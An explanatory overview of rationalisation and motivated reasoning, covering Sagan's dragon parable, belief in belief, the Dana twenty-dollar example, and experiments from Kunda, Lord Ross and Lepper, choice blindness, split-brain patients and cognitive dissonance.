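# Rationalisation in motivated reasoning: defending a wanted belief while still tracking the facts

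## What rationalisation is, and why an excuse can reveal knowledge

Motivated reasoning happens when the wish to reach a particular conclusion steers a person's reasoning. Psychologists have studied it in judgements about health, politics and people's own characters, and economists and philosophers also have theories of it. Rationalisation is giving other people reasons for a conclusion one already favoured. Those reasons can be poor, but they can also reveal what the person knows, because someone who defends a false claim very skilfully may partly understand the facts that make it false. The standard illustration is a parable about a dragon.

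### The dragon in the garage

In *The Dragon In My Garage*, a chapter of a 1995 book, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagines telling a visitor that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. The visitor looks in and sees a ladder, some empty paint cans and an old tricycle. Sagan says he neglected to mention that the dragon is invisible. The visitor suggests spreading flour on the floor to catch footprints, but Sagan replies that the dragon floats. An infrared sensor won't detect the flames because they give off no heat, and spray paint won't stick because the dragon has no body. If no conceivable test could count against the dragon, Sagan asks, how does it differ from no dragon at all? He adds that the visitor has learned only that "something funny is going on inside my head".

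Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, tried to say what the funny thing is. In Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Belief* (2007) the parable supports a conclusion about the owner's mind, which "must have an accurate model of the situation" somewhere in it. Set out in steps, the inference runs like this:

1. The owner has an excuse for each test as soon as the visitor proposes it, before anyone has run it.
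2. Only a test that is going to find nothing needs an excuse.
3. So the owner expects these tests to find nothing.
4. Someone whose expectations came from a belief in the dragon would expect at least some of the tests to find something.
5. So the owner's expectations come from somewhere else, namely a picture of the garage with no dragon in it.

The timing of an excuse affects what it reveals. In Sagan's text, the owner says the dragon is invisible after the visitor has looked inside, so this first excuse shows only that the owner can see an empty garage too. The excuses about flour, heat and paint come before any test, when the visitor has only suggested one. In Yudkowsky's retelling, the first excuse also comes early, with the claimant saying the dragon is invisible before anyone has set out. A critic would challenge step 4, since a person could sincerely believe in a dragon that floats.

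### Belief in belief

To explain why anyone would defend a dragon they do not expect to meet, Yudkowsky borrowed an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Breaking the Spell* (2006), Dennett distinguishes believing in God from believing in *belief* in God. People who believe in belief think that being sure God exists is a good thing, which they should encourage in others and try to restore in themselves when it flags. Many people believe in both, but an atheist can believe only in belief, and think it would be wonderful to be able to believe in God. Dennett finds the same attitude outside religion. Citizens who think that democracy depends on public faith in it will point out its flaws and then hurry to add that they are not so bad. Scientific authorities who discover a fraudulent result must choose between rejecting it quietly and having a public row that might damage trust in science.

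Dennett's believer in belief could, in principle, put the attitude into words as "I ought to believe this", but Yudkowsky doubts that many people could do so even privately. They admire believing, and to admit that they only admire it is to admit that they fall short. The attitude may therefore stay wordless. The dragon's owner may just flinch at the thought of public ridicule, or of losing a self-image as the person who discovered the dragon, and the flinch is enough to produce the excuses. The accurate picture can be wordless too. Most people open a garage door expecting no dragon without ever thinking the words "there is no dragon in my garage". On Yudkowsky's account, an owner who also really believed in the dragon would risk a prediction, and perhaps agree to give up the claim if it failed.

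The phrase "belief in belief" has two senses. LessWrong Wiki's *Belief in belief*, a reference page from the forum associated with Yudkowsky's essays, defines it as a conflict between the model of the world that a person claims to have and the model that explains their actions and expectations. Dennett's sense is wider and includes a contented theist who wants others to share the faith but has no such conflict. The narrower sense fits the dragon's owner, who thinks that they hold, or ought to hold, a belief that their expectations do not reflect. In this sense, the *professed belief* is the one a person states and defends, to others or to themselves. The *retained model* is a more accurate representation of the facts that still guides some of the person's predictions or actions while they profess something else.

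### Dana and the twenty-dollar bill

Several related terms describe people who reason badly in their own favour, and one example can illustrate them all. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) describes Dana, who buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She notices at once but walks away, telling herself that a man who can't hand out correct change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that a couple of last week's papers were wet, and that almost everyone keeps extra change. If she had seen a stranger pocket the same bill, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

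Dana wants to conclude that she may keep the money. This is a *directional goal*, a wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than whichever one is true. If she wanted the right answer even if it meant giving up the money, she would have an *accuracy goal*. A person can have both goals at once. Her reasoning is motivated to the extent that the directional goal influences it.

It is also *rationalisation*, on Schwitzgebel and Ellis's account. Dana offers explicit reasons for believing that keeping the bill is permissible, but she looked for them only after she already favoured that belief. She favoured it because of the money, which is no evidence that it is true. The money also lowered the standard that her reasons had to meet, yet she doesn't mention it in any of them. She is at least minimally sincere, because she accepts, for the moment and perhaps weakly, that the reasons support her.

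A person can reach a conclusion first and look for reasons afterwards without rationalising. If an ice-cream manufacturers' group reports that eating large amounts of ice cream prolongs life, a reader may assume the study is bad and then look for the flaw. Schwitzgebel and Ellis do not count this as rationalisation, because the reader has good grounds for suspicion.

They propose two questions for telling the cases apart. Without these reasons, would the person have stayed about as confident, with other reasons or with none? And without the preference, would the same reasons have seemed good enough? For rationalisers, the answer tends to be yes to the first and no to the second. Schwitzgebel's earlier *A Theory of Rationalization* (2015) illustrates the first question with Philip, a character who defends slave-ownership over a lifetime. As his education proceeds, he replaces each argument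 with a better, more sophisticated one, but his commitment doesn't change.

Neither question is decisive. A strongly motivated person may give up when they can't find a passable reason, and a habitual rationaliser will sometimes find an excellent argument. Rationalising also does not require getting the facts wrong, since Dana never doubts that she has a twenty in her hand.

Suppose instead that a friend asks Dana why she hurried off, and she answers that she was afraid of missing her bus. She believes this, but she actually hurried because of the money and did not notice. This is *confabulation*, a false explanation of oneself, given without intent to deceive, because introspection or memory does not supply the true cause. Jefferson, a philosopher writing in the journal *Topoi*, argues that confabulation is mainly about explaining oneself, while rationalisation is mainly about justifying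 oneself. Dana's remark "I kept it because he sold me wet papers" does both, since it says why she kept the money and claims that she did no wrong.

Now suppose that Dana glimpses a numeral that looks wrong, pushes the bill into her bag without a second look, and by evening believes she got the right change. She has *deceived herself*, because she acquired a false belief through her own motivated handling of the evidence. Philosophers dispute whether such a person also still believes the truth. Finally, suppose that the seller runs after her and asks about the bill, and Dana says it is a one, knowing that it is not. She is *lying*, and since she does not accept her own statement even weakly, Schwitzgebel and Ellis would not call it rationalisation.

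### Bacon, Jones and a dispute about causes

Francis Bacon described the habit in *The New Organon* in 1620, long before psychologists named it. He wrote that once people have adopted an opinion, they use everything else to support it, and neglect or explain away contrary instances even when these are more numerous. He tells of a man whose companions showed him a temple picture of people who had made vows to the gods and survived a shipwreck. When they asked whether he now admitted the gods' power, he asked where he could see the pictures of those who had made vows and drowned.

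Bacon had two explanations. One is desire, because "what a man had rather were true he more readily believes". The other is that positive instances excite the intellect more than negative ones do. He thought this happens even without desire, delight or vanity, although a single negative instance does more to test a general rule.

The psychological use of "rationalisation" dates from a short talk the British psychoanalyst Ernest Jones gave at a congress in Salzburg in spring 1908. Sigmund Freud recalled the occasion in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday* (1929) and credited Jones with an "indispensable term". In the version reprinted in *Papers on Psycho-Analysis*, Jones (1913) argued that everyone feels that, as a rational creature, they must be able to give a connected and logical account of their conduct and opinions. When the real cause of an act or belief is unacceptable,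 they therefore supply a false one that sounds reasonable. Jones at first reserved "rationalisation" for explanations meant mainly for other people and called the private kind "evasions", then suggested using one word for both.

Jones's main example of the private kind is a man from a Baptist family who makes a show of weighing the evidence for and against his sect, and finds the case for it overwhelming. The same arguments seem obviously fallacious to a man from a Catholic family. Jones's example of the public kind comes from medicine. Doctors once gave hysterical patients valerian because they believed its smell drove a wandering womb back into place. Later doctors dropped the theory but kept the drug, and their teachers, who had to give students a reason for using it, said that it was an "antispasmodic".

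Jones described rationalisation as a false account of causes, so much of what he described would now count as confabulation. He also treated resistance to questions about a belief's origin as grounds for suspicion, which is risky. His Baptist is offended when someone tells him that he believes because his father did, but a man who had weighed the evidence would be offended too. Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that quickly assuming other people are rationalising can itself be a rationalisation, a convenient way to dismiss their views.

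Psychologists later disagreed about Bacon's two explanations. In the 1970s many of them attributed biased judgements to mental short cuts and prior beliefs rather than to wishes. Dana's case shows how this could happen. If the seller has given her correct change a hundred times, she has good reason to expect a one, and may put a twenty in her bag without noticing. The mistake benefits her, but she would have made it just as readily if the seller had short-changed her. The two explanations often predict the same error, so the experiments of the time could not easily settle the dispute. Ziva Kunda's influential 1990 theory included both, proposing that wishes work through ordinary thinking, mostly by influencing which memories and rules a person consults.

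### Three readings of a false claim

When the seller catches up with Dana, the bag is shut and the bill inside is a twenty, but Dana says it is a one. She may be lying. She may be sincerely mistaken, either through inattention or through self-deception so complete that she retains nothing of the truth. Or she may profess that the bill is a one while retaining a model in which it is a twenty. Each of these readings fits her words, but they predict different things about the rest of her behaviour.

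| Reading | A private bet, at even odds, that the bill is a one | A request to open the bag | What she does when alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying | Declines, unless her reputation is worth more than the stake | Resists, with excuses that fit a twenty | Spends a twenty, and could admit it to a trusted friend |
| Sincerely mistaken | Accepts | Opens it and is surprised | Plans her shopping around a one |
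| Professed belief with a retained model | Hesitates or declines, while insisting that she would win | Finds reasons not to, and may feel them to be good ones | Avoids looking, or drifts into plans that need a twenty |

Each of these tendencies has exceptions. A sincerely mistaken Dana may refuse the bet because she dislikes gambling or resents the accusation. The third reading is even harder to identify, because a retained model by definition guides only some of a person's predictions and actions. Dana might take the bet, consistent with the belief she professes, and still keep the bag shut.

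Sincere error is the easiest of the three to rule out, since the facts should surprise a person who is simply wrong. It is much harder to tell a liar from someone with a retained model, because both expect what the facts will show. The difference is whether Dana would admit the truth to herself, which an observer cannot see directly.

Dennett tells a story that shows how bad this problem can get. Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, came under suspicion in 1951 of spying for the Soviet Union, moved to Lebanon and fled to Moscow in 1963. According to a rumour, the British had sent him there with information they were happy for the Soviets to have. If that was true, they no longer needed to know which side he was on, because a British patriot posing as a traitor would have done the same things as a Soviet agent posing as a British patriot. Dennett asked Sir Maurice Oldfield, a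 retired head of the British service MI6, whether the rumour was true. Oldfield said it was rubbish, and Dennett pointed out that he would have said the same if it were true.

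## How a wanted conclusion steers the search for reasons

When Dana justified keeping the twenty-dollar bill, it did not occur to her that the seller might have to make up the difference himself, although she could easily have worked that out. Kunda (1990) proposed a mechanism for this kind of selective thinking in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, and much of the later research starts from it.

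### Kunda's account

According to Kunda, people cannot believe something merely because they want to. Someone who wants a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and the wish affects how she builds it. She searches her memory for support. If she doesn't find enough, she combines things she knows into new beliefs that help. She picks rules of inference that support the conclusion, and judges new evidence by the beliefs and rules she has picked. She accepts the conclusion if the case holds together, but not otherwise.

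Some of the evidence about memory comes from an experiment that Kunda ran with Sanitioso and Fong. They led some students to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable, then asked them to recall their own past behaviour. Students who wanted to be introverts recalled introverted memories first, and recalled more of them. In a companion study, such students also produced introverted memories faster and extraverted ones more slowly. The speeds are useful evidence because a student who only wanted to make a good impression could choose which memories to report, but would have less control over how quickly they came.

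People also invent beliefs to support the conclusion they want. Kunda and Klein told students that they would play a history trivia game as either the partner or the opponent of a man, and showed them a sample of his play in which he got everything right. Future partners rated him better at history than future opponents did. The opponents also thought that the average student was better at the game and that luck mattered more, both of which would make his perfect score less impressive.

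It is harder to show that people choose rules of inference to suit the conclusion they want. In a well-known puzzle, a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. People are told how reliable the witness is and the prior probability that a cab is green, and then estimate the chance that this one was. Most ignore the prior probability. Ginossar and Trope asked some people to answer as the lawyer for the green cab company, and they did use the prior probability, giving much lower estimates when green cabs were rare. Kunda counts this as a search for a convenient rule, but concedes that the "lawyers" may just have thought harder about all the rules. To rule that out, the experimenters would have had to show that the same people drop the rule when it hurts their client.

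To study how people judge evidence, Kunda and Sherman had participants read a detailed description of a study in which caffeine either sped up or slowed down a serious disease. Heavy caffeine consumers doubted the study if it found harm, and light consumers doubted it if it found a benefit. The doubters also listed fewer strengths in its methods and gave lower ratings to features like the sample size and the prestige of the research institution.

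A person who has reasoned like this feels that she has been fair, which Kunda calls the "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from Pyszczynski and Greenberg. She did consult real memories and rules, but she does not notice that she consulted only some of them, that a different wish would have led her to others, or that she might be able to justify the opposite conclusion on another day.

Kunda's reasoner therefore differs from the owner of the dragon, who seems to expect each test to fail. She remembers the information needed for a more accurate answer but may never have put it together. If she has not, it need not guide her predictions, and she can be sincerely mistaken. Experiments on reasoning alone do not settle whether some people also have a retained model.

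### Why a plausible case sets a limit

A reasoner can usually move only some way towards the conclusion she wants, because she needs a case that looks good to her. Kunda and colleagues praised either introversion or extraversion to people they had selected as known extraverts or known introverts. Both groups described themselves as less extraverted when introversion was praised. But the extraverts still rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did, because they remembered too many occasions, such as parties, when they had been outgoing.

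A wish also has little effect when the available information can't support the wanted conclusion. Berscheid and colleagues showed people a taped discussion among three strangers, and the viewers most liked the one they expected to date. Omoto and Borgida told white men that they would date a white woman, but gave them only dull facts about her, such as her favourite foods and colours. These men paid attention to the facts but did not rate her any more highly than men who expected only a brief meeting. Kunda's explanation is that such facts can't justify the belief that a date will be delightful.

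Sports fans also depend on the material available to them. Gilovich reminded fans of a losing team about a fluke that might have decided the game, and their confidence in a rematch recovered. Without a fluke, they lost some faith in the team. Dunning and colleagues found that people are especially likely to call themselves above average on vague traits such as sensitivity, which each person can define to suit themselves. The tendency shrank when the researchers supplied a definition.

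Kunda infers from such results that people consult their prior knowledge, because it limits their answers, but consult only part of it, because their answers still shift towards what they wish were true. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. A person might instead consult all of her prior knowledge and then compromise between what she found and what she wants, which would produce the same modest shift.

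Because of this limit, motivated reasoners are most likely to mislead themselves when information is ambiguous. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews evidence that the bias is strongest in these cases, and that people who meet overwhelming contrary evidence may reach a tipping point and change their minds.

### More scrutiny, or a different kind

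Gilovich suggested that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they dislike. They can usually answer yes to the first question, because some supporting evidence nearly always turns up, and no to the second, because nearly all evidence has a flaw. A person could apply the stricter second standard by examining the evidence for longer or by looking for something else in it. Hutmacher and colleagues call these the quantity and quality of processing, and point out that both could be involved.

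*Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, from Decision Science News, describes a simple experiment that Peter Ditto and David Lopez designed in 1992 to test how much checking people do before they accept a result. Participants were told that they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each put a drop of saliva on a strip and watched for it to turn green. Some were told that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so it gave bad news to the half who had been told that green meant no deficiency. These people waited longer before accepting that the test was over and were more likely to repeat it. They also thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result.

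People treat arguments the same way. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, work harder to refute them and then judge them weaker. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, observe the same habit in their fellow scientists, who accept a result that confirms their hypothesis more or less at face value. After a contrary result, scientists look for faults in the study and recode the variables, and they reconsider the hypothesis only if that fails.

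The evidence for a change of kind comes from a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Only about a fifth of people get this right. Many turn over the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back, and leave the 7 alone.

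Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, gave people a reason to want a rule to be false. A questionnaire sorted 44 students into high or low "emotional lability", roughly the strength and changeability of their emotions. The experimenter then described a study of monks and rabbis and asked the students to test the rule that everyone in it with low lability, or in another version high lability, had died early. The cards showed a low-lability man, a high-lability man, an early death and a late death. Of the students whose own type the rule linked to early death, 46 per cent chose the right two cards, compared with 10 per cent of the others.

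In a second experiment, with 80 students, the rules were stereotypes such as "All women are bad drivers". People who tested a negative stereotype of their own group succeeded 52 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for everyone else, including people who tested a flattering stereotype of their own group. In both experiments nearly everyone chose the obvious card, but the groups differed in how often they chose the card that people usually overlook.

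In the lability experiment each student had to choose exactly two cards, so the threatened students differed from the others in which evidence they looked at, not how much. Extra effort is also a poor explanation for their success, since Dawson and colleagues note that offering money for the right answer generally makes people keener without making them successful. They did not report how long anyone took, so longer thought may have contributed. The threatened students tested the rule properly because they wanted it to be false, which shows that a wish can improve reasoning.

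The most famous experiment in this area does not fit neatly on either side. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, studied opinions about capital punishment. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 48 with firm views, half in favour and half against. Each read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding. The students first saw only the result, then the method, along with criticisms of it, and rated the study on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure online with 118 people. These are the average ratings of how well the researchers had conducted each study:

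| Invented study | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds that executions deter murder | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| Finds that they do not | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |

Each side preferred the study that agreed with it, in both decades and by similar margins. The students in 1979 made sensible complaints about small samples, non-random selection and missing controls, but mainly against the study they disagreed with. Because the experimenters gave everyone the criticisms, the experiment shows that people weigh flaws unequally, but not that they would have looked for the flaws themselves.

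### Where the bias enters

A wish could affect what a person recalls, what she chooses to read, how she evaluates it, or how she revises her belief. Hutmacher and colleagues reviewed the evidence for each of these effects.

In a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, people remembered congenial information only slightly better than uncongenial information, and the difference varied widely between studies. (A later section covers memory for feedback about oneself, which is a separate matter.) People show a clearer average preference for congenial sources when choosing what to read or hear, but this also varies. One reason is that a motivated person may want to know the other side's case. Highly prejudiced people, for instance, pay close attention to facts that contradict a stereotype in order to explain them away. Someone who remembers an inconvenient fact may therefore be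 fair-minded or preparing a rebuttal, and researchers cannot tell which from a memory test.

This problem does not arise when a person evaluates evidence she already has and decides how much weight to give it. Hutmacher and colleagues think that evaluation provides the clearest cases of motivated reasoning, and researchers have looked for it there most often. Timing also matters. In experiments by Tetlock that Kunda describes, people who expected to justify their views to others showed less bias, but only if they learned this before they saw the information. Telling them later, when they had already taken the information in and were about to give their judgement, made no difference.

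The dispute about revision began with the capital punishment experiment, in which students reported how their own opinions had changed after reading both studies. Supporters said they had become more supportive, by 1.5 points on average, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points the other way, so the mixed evidence had apparently driven the two sides further apart. Guess and Coppock point out that no replication has found this polarisation when researchers instead asked for people's opinions before and after and took the difference. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarisation does happen to some people, but not often.

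The original experiment also had no control condition, since everyone read one study from each side. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned nearly 700 people to read different mixtures of studies. Each study against deterrence lowered conservatives' belief in it by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and each study in favour raised liberals' belief by about a third of a point. Both groups moved towards the evidence, even when they probably did not want it. There is a hint of the same pattern in the 1979 data, where students on both sides moved towards a study's result when they had not yet seen the criticisms.

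So people can call a study poor and still learn from it. This is a problem for the simplest account of motivated reasoning, in which judging a study harshly protects the belief. It also suggests that what people say about evidence is an imperfect guide to how it affects them.

Sommer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that motives cannot influence belief revision itself. As Hutmacher and colleagues explain the proposal, people have some control over what evidence they look at and how they examine it, but once they have finished evaluating it, the belief changes automatically. If so, a person who wants to keep a belief can protect it only before that point, for example by leaving a letter unopened or finding fault with its writer.

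Other researchers think that revision itself is lopsided. In a typical experiment, people estimate their own chance of various misfortunes, learn how common each one is, and estimate again. They tend to change their estimates more after good news than after bad. Critics reply that the pattern may be a statistical artefact. Suppose a man thinks 40 per cent of people get a certain illness and, because he exercises, puts his own risk at 25 per cent. He then learns that the true average is 30 per cent. This is good news, because the illness is rarer than he thought, and he should lower his estimate. But a researcher who compares the 30 with his 25 will record it as bad news and count his lower estimate as a failure to learn from it. Garrett and Sharot responded with further tests in which the asymmetry remained, and Hutmacher and colleagues regard the question as open. If the asymmetry is real,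 it could still come from how people evaluate good and bad news before they revise their estimates, which would be compatible with Sommer's proposal.

### Wishes or prior beliefs

People who want the death penalty to deter murder usually also believe that it does, so much of the same data fits Bacon's second explanation, that people favour what they already think even when they have no wish for it to be true. Druckman and McGrath raised this objection in 2019, as did Tappin, Pennycook and Rand in 2020. Hutmacher and colleagues call it the problem of observational equivalence, because a wish and a prior belief would lead to the same behaviour.

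A prior belief can affect how credible a study seems even when the reader has no wish for the belief to be true. Suppose a woman is 90 per cent sure that executions deter murder, and does not care whether they do. She thinks that half of all studies are sound and always get the right answer, that the other half are no better than a coin toss, and that she cannot tell which are which by reading them. Out of 100 studies, she would expect 30 to find no deterrence. Of these, 25 would be unsound studies that got that result by chance, and 5 would be sound studies, because she allows a 10 per cent chance that she is wrong. If she reads one of the 30, she should give it a 5 in 30, or 17 per cent, chance of being sound. She would expect the other 70 to find deterrence, 45 of them sound, so she should give a study with that result a 64 per cent chance of being sound.

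She now rates two studies with identical methods very differently, as the Stanford students did, even though she doesn't wish for either answer. The study she distrusts should still lower her confidence in deterrence from 90 to 75 per cent. If she reads one study of each kind, they cancel out and she ends at 90 again. In this simple case, then, lopsided ratings are not evidence of a wish, but polarisation after mixed evidence would be hard to explain without one. This is a problem for the motivational view, because the ratings are the part of the 1979 experiment that replicates well.

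The objection applies to the other experiments too. Healthy students have good reason to doubt a strip of paper that indicates they are ill, and to wait a little longer for it to change. Dawson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people did better on the selection task when they merely suspected that the rule was false. A student who expects a long life might suspect that a rule is false if it implies she will die early. The flattering stereotypes in the second experiment show that familiarity with a stereotype is not enough to improve performance, but people may also find insults to their own group less believable than compliments.

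Kunda had anticipated the problem in a 1987 study, in which men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men, who presumably held the same general beliefs about caffeine, showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the health risk as minor. In the trivia game, the experimenters avoided the problem by choosing partners and opponents at random, so a person's role was no evidence of how much history he knew. Both studies are therefore better evidence of the influence of wishes than the more famous experiments.

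Celniker and Ditto (2024) tried to separate the effects of beliefs and wishes. They asked people whether a policy works and, separately, whether they support it, then showed them an invented study of that policy. Some people rated the study's methods knowing what it had found, while others rated them without knowing. These blind ratings could not depend on whether the result was welcome or plausible, so they gave a baseline for how the methods should be rated. Most earlier experiments lacked this baseline, so they could not show whether supporters rated a study too generously or opponents rated it too harshly. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, both beliefs and wishes contributed to the bias.

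This is the best answer so far to the charge that prior beliefs explain everything, but it doesn't settle the matter. Hutmacher and colleagues object that people may believe a policy works because they want it to, or want it because they believe it works, and asking two questions doesn't show which. A prior belief may itself result from years of choosing agreeable newspapers.

Wishes and expectations may also be harder to separate than either side assumes. Kunda admits that a wish might only make people ask a leading question, such as "Am I extraverted?" People who test an idea tend to look for cases that fit it, whether or not they care about the answer. Sanitioso found that students recalled more extraverted things about themselves, and rated themselves as more extraverted, when he asked whether they were extraverts than when he asked whether they were introverts. A wish may do more, such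 as making a person keep asking hostile questions until one gives the wanted answer, but Kunda thought that none of the experiments available in 1990 required this explanation.

If leading questions cause most of the bias, asking a different question should reduce it. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) returned to capital punishment to test this in *Considering the opposite*. Telling people to be objective and unbiased made no difference, but asking them what they would have thought of the same study if it had found the opposite result removed the bias. The general instruction probably failed because people with an illusion of objectivity believe they are already following it.

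### Whether skilled reasoners are more biased

Kunda's account leaves the effect of reasoning skill uncertain. A skilled reasoner has more rules to choose from and can build a better case, but she should also be harder to convince with a bad one.

Kahan (2013) found that people who scored highest on a test of reflective thinking were the most likely to assess evidence along ideological lines. If the bias came from relying on intuition, one would expect the opposite. In the 2017 study that gave "motivated numeracy" its name, Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic showed people a table of invented results in which comparing the raw counts gave the wrong answer and comparing the proportions gave the right one. When the table was about a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When the same kind of table was about a gun ban and crime, they did better mainly if the correct answer suited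 their politics. The gap between left and right was therefore widest among the most numerate. The natural interpretation is that people accept the easy answer if they like it, and do the arithmetic only if they don't.

Later work has not supported the link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between the two in a large probability sample of Americans. The wider literature is split. Hutmacher and colleagues cite studies in which better scientific reasoning and more open-minded thinking went with less bias, others in which able people used their abilities to defend what they already thought, and recent ones that found no stable differences between individuals. Prior beliefs also complicate the question, because people who are good with numbers may have read more about gun control and have firmer views on it, which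 would make them more sceptical of a surprising table even if they had no preference about the result.

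## How reasons are supplied after a choice

In Kunda's account, people look for reasons while they are still settling on a conclusion. People also give reasons for choices they have already made, and in some experiments those reasons can't be right, because the experimenter secretly controlled what the person chose. The people in most of these experiments never knew the true cause, so their explanations do not hide an accurate account of it. In this they differ from someone who defends a wanted belief while still tracking the facts, though both can give false explanations fluently.

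### Explaining a choice whose cause went unseen

Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, the shoppers mentioned qualities such as the knit or the weave. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

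Nisbett and Wilson (1977) discussed this study and others like it in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, arguing that people often can't observe what causes their behaviour and explain it with common-sense theories about why people do things. Shoppers usually choose stockings for their quality, so a shopper who finds herself holding the pair on the right concludes that she liked its quality. People who only hear an experiment described often guess the same causes as those who took part, which suggests that the participants had no special access to the causes of their own behaviour. On this view, people can still explain their behaviour correctly, but they usually do it by inference.

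Tom Stafford, a psychologist who wrote a commentary on Cushman's *Rationalization is rational* (2020), doubts that the stockings study shows this much. The shoppers did not know that the researchers would sort their choices by position, so their failure to mention position does not prove that they could not detect its influence. They were also asked an impossible question, since no pair was better than the others, and a person might reasonably give a psychologist some answer and then defend it. A shopper who said she chose on quality could even be right. Suppose she works from left to right and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse than the last. She will tend to choose a pair on the right, even though she compared only quality.

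### Choice blindness

People sometimes give reasons for a choice they did not make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but for three of the fifteen pairs he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other face. By the most inclusive count, participants detected 26 per cent of the swaps. Some participants who missed a swap praised features, such as earrings, that only the substituted face had. The researchers found few differences in detail, emotion or confidence between explanations given after missed swaps and explanations of real choices.

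People can fail to notice when their answers to moral questions are reversed, though they might be expected to know their moral opinions better than their taste in strangers' faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had 160 people fill in a questionnaire with twelve moral statements. A hidden patch of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that agreement with a statement now looked like agreement with its opposite. When participants went back over their answers, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53 per cent argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. For *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), the team surveyed 162 Swedish voters shortly before a general election and secretly moved their answers towards the opposing political bloc. The voters noticed at most 22 per cent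 of the altered answers, and 92 per cent of voters accepted the false overall score.

Most of the participants who had missed the swapped faces told the researchers that they would notice such a trick if anyone tried it on them, so they were probably sincere, although some participants may have noticed a swap and politely kept quiet. The reasons participants gave could not have been the reasons for their choice, because they had chosen a different face.

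Pärnamets, Johansson and Hall, in another commentary on Cushman, add details that complicate this account. People who defend an answer they never gave often move towards it in later choices, as if they had persuaded themselves. Others go back to their original choice and ignore the arguments they have just made against it. Some accept the swapped item but sincerely tell the experimenter that they have no idea why they chose it.

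### Split-brain patients

Michael Gazzaniga studied epilepsy patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain. In these patients, an image on the left side of the visual field reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand but usually can't speak. Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a snow scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right, and asked him to point to related pictures. His left hand pointed to a shovel and his right hand to a chicken. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

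The hemisphere that produced this explanation had received no information about snow. P.S. therefore confabulated, as the shoppers may have done, but unlike in their case, his right hemisphere did represent the snow and guided his hand while he said something else. That comes close to a retained model. But surgery had cut the information off from his speech, and he had no wish to believe his explanation about the chicken shed. Stafford also warns that such unusual patients can show what people are capable of, but not how often healthy people do it.

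### Changing an attitude to fit an act

A person who can't justify something she has done may change her attitude until the act makes sense. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people find inconsistency among their beliefs, desires and actions uncomfortable, and are motivated to remove it. He called this discomfort *cognitive dissonance*. People can't undo an act, so they often adjust the attitude instead.

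Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) tested this by having students spend about an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs on a board. They then paid some of the students $1, and others $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. Later, each student rated how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to 5. Students who had told no lie gave an average rating of −0.45, those who had lied for $20 gave −0.05, and those who had lied for $1 gave 1.35. Festinger argued that $20 is a good enough reason to tell a small lie, whereas the students paid $1 lacked a good reason and made the lie less false by deciding that they had somewhat enjoyed the tasks.

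Daryl Bem offered a rival explanation that does not involve discomfort. An observer who hears someone praise a task for only a dollar will conclude that he probably means it, and Bem thought the student draws the same conclusion about himself. On this account the student, like the stocking shoppers, works out his attitude as an outside observer would.

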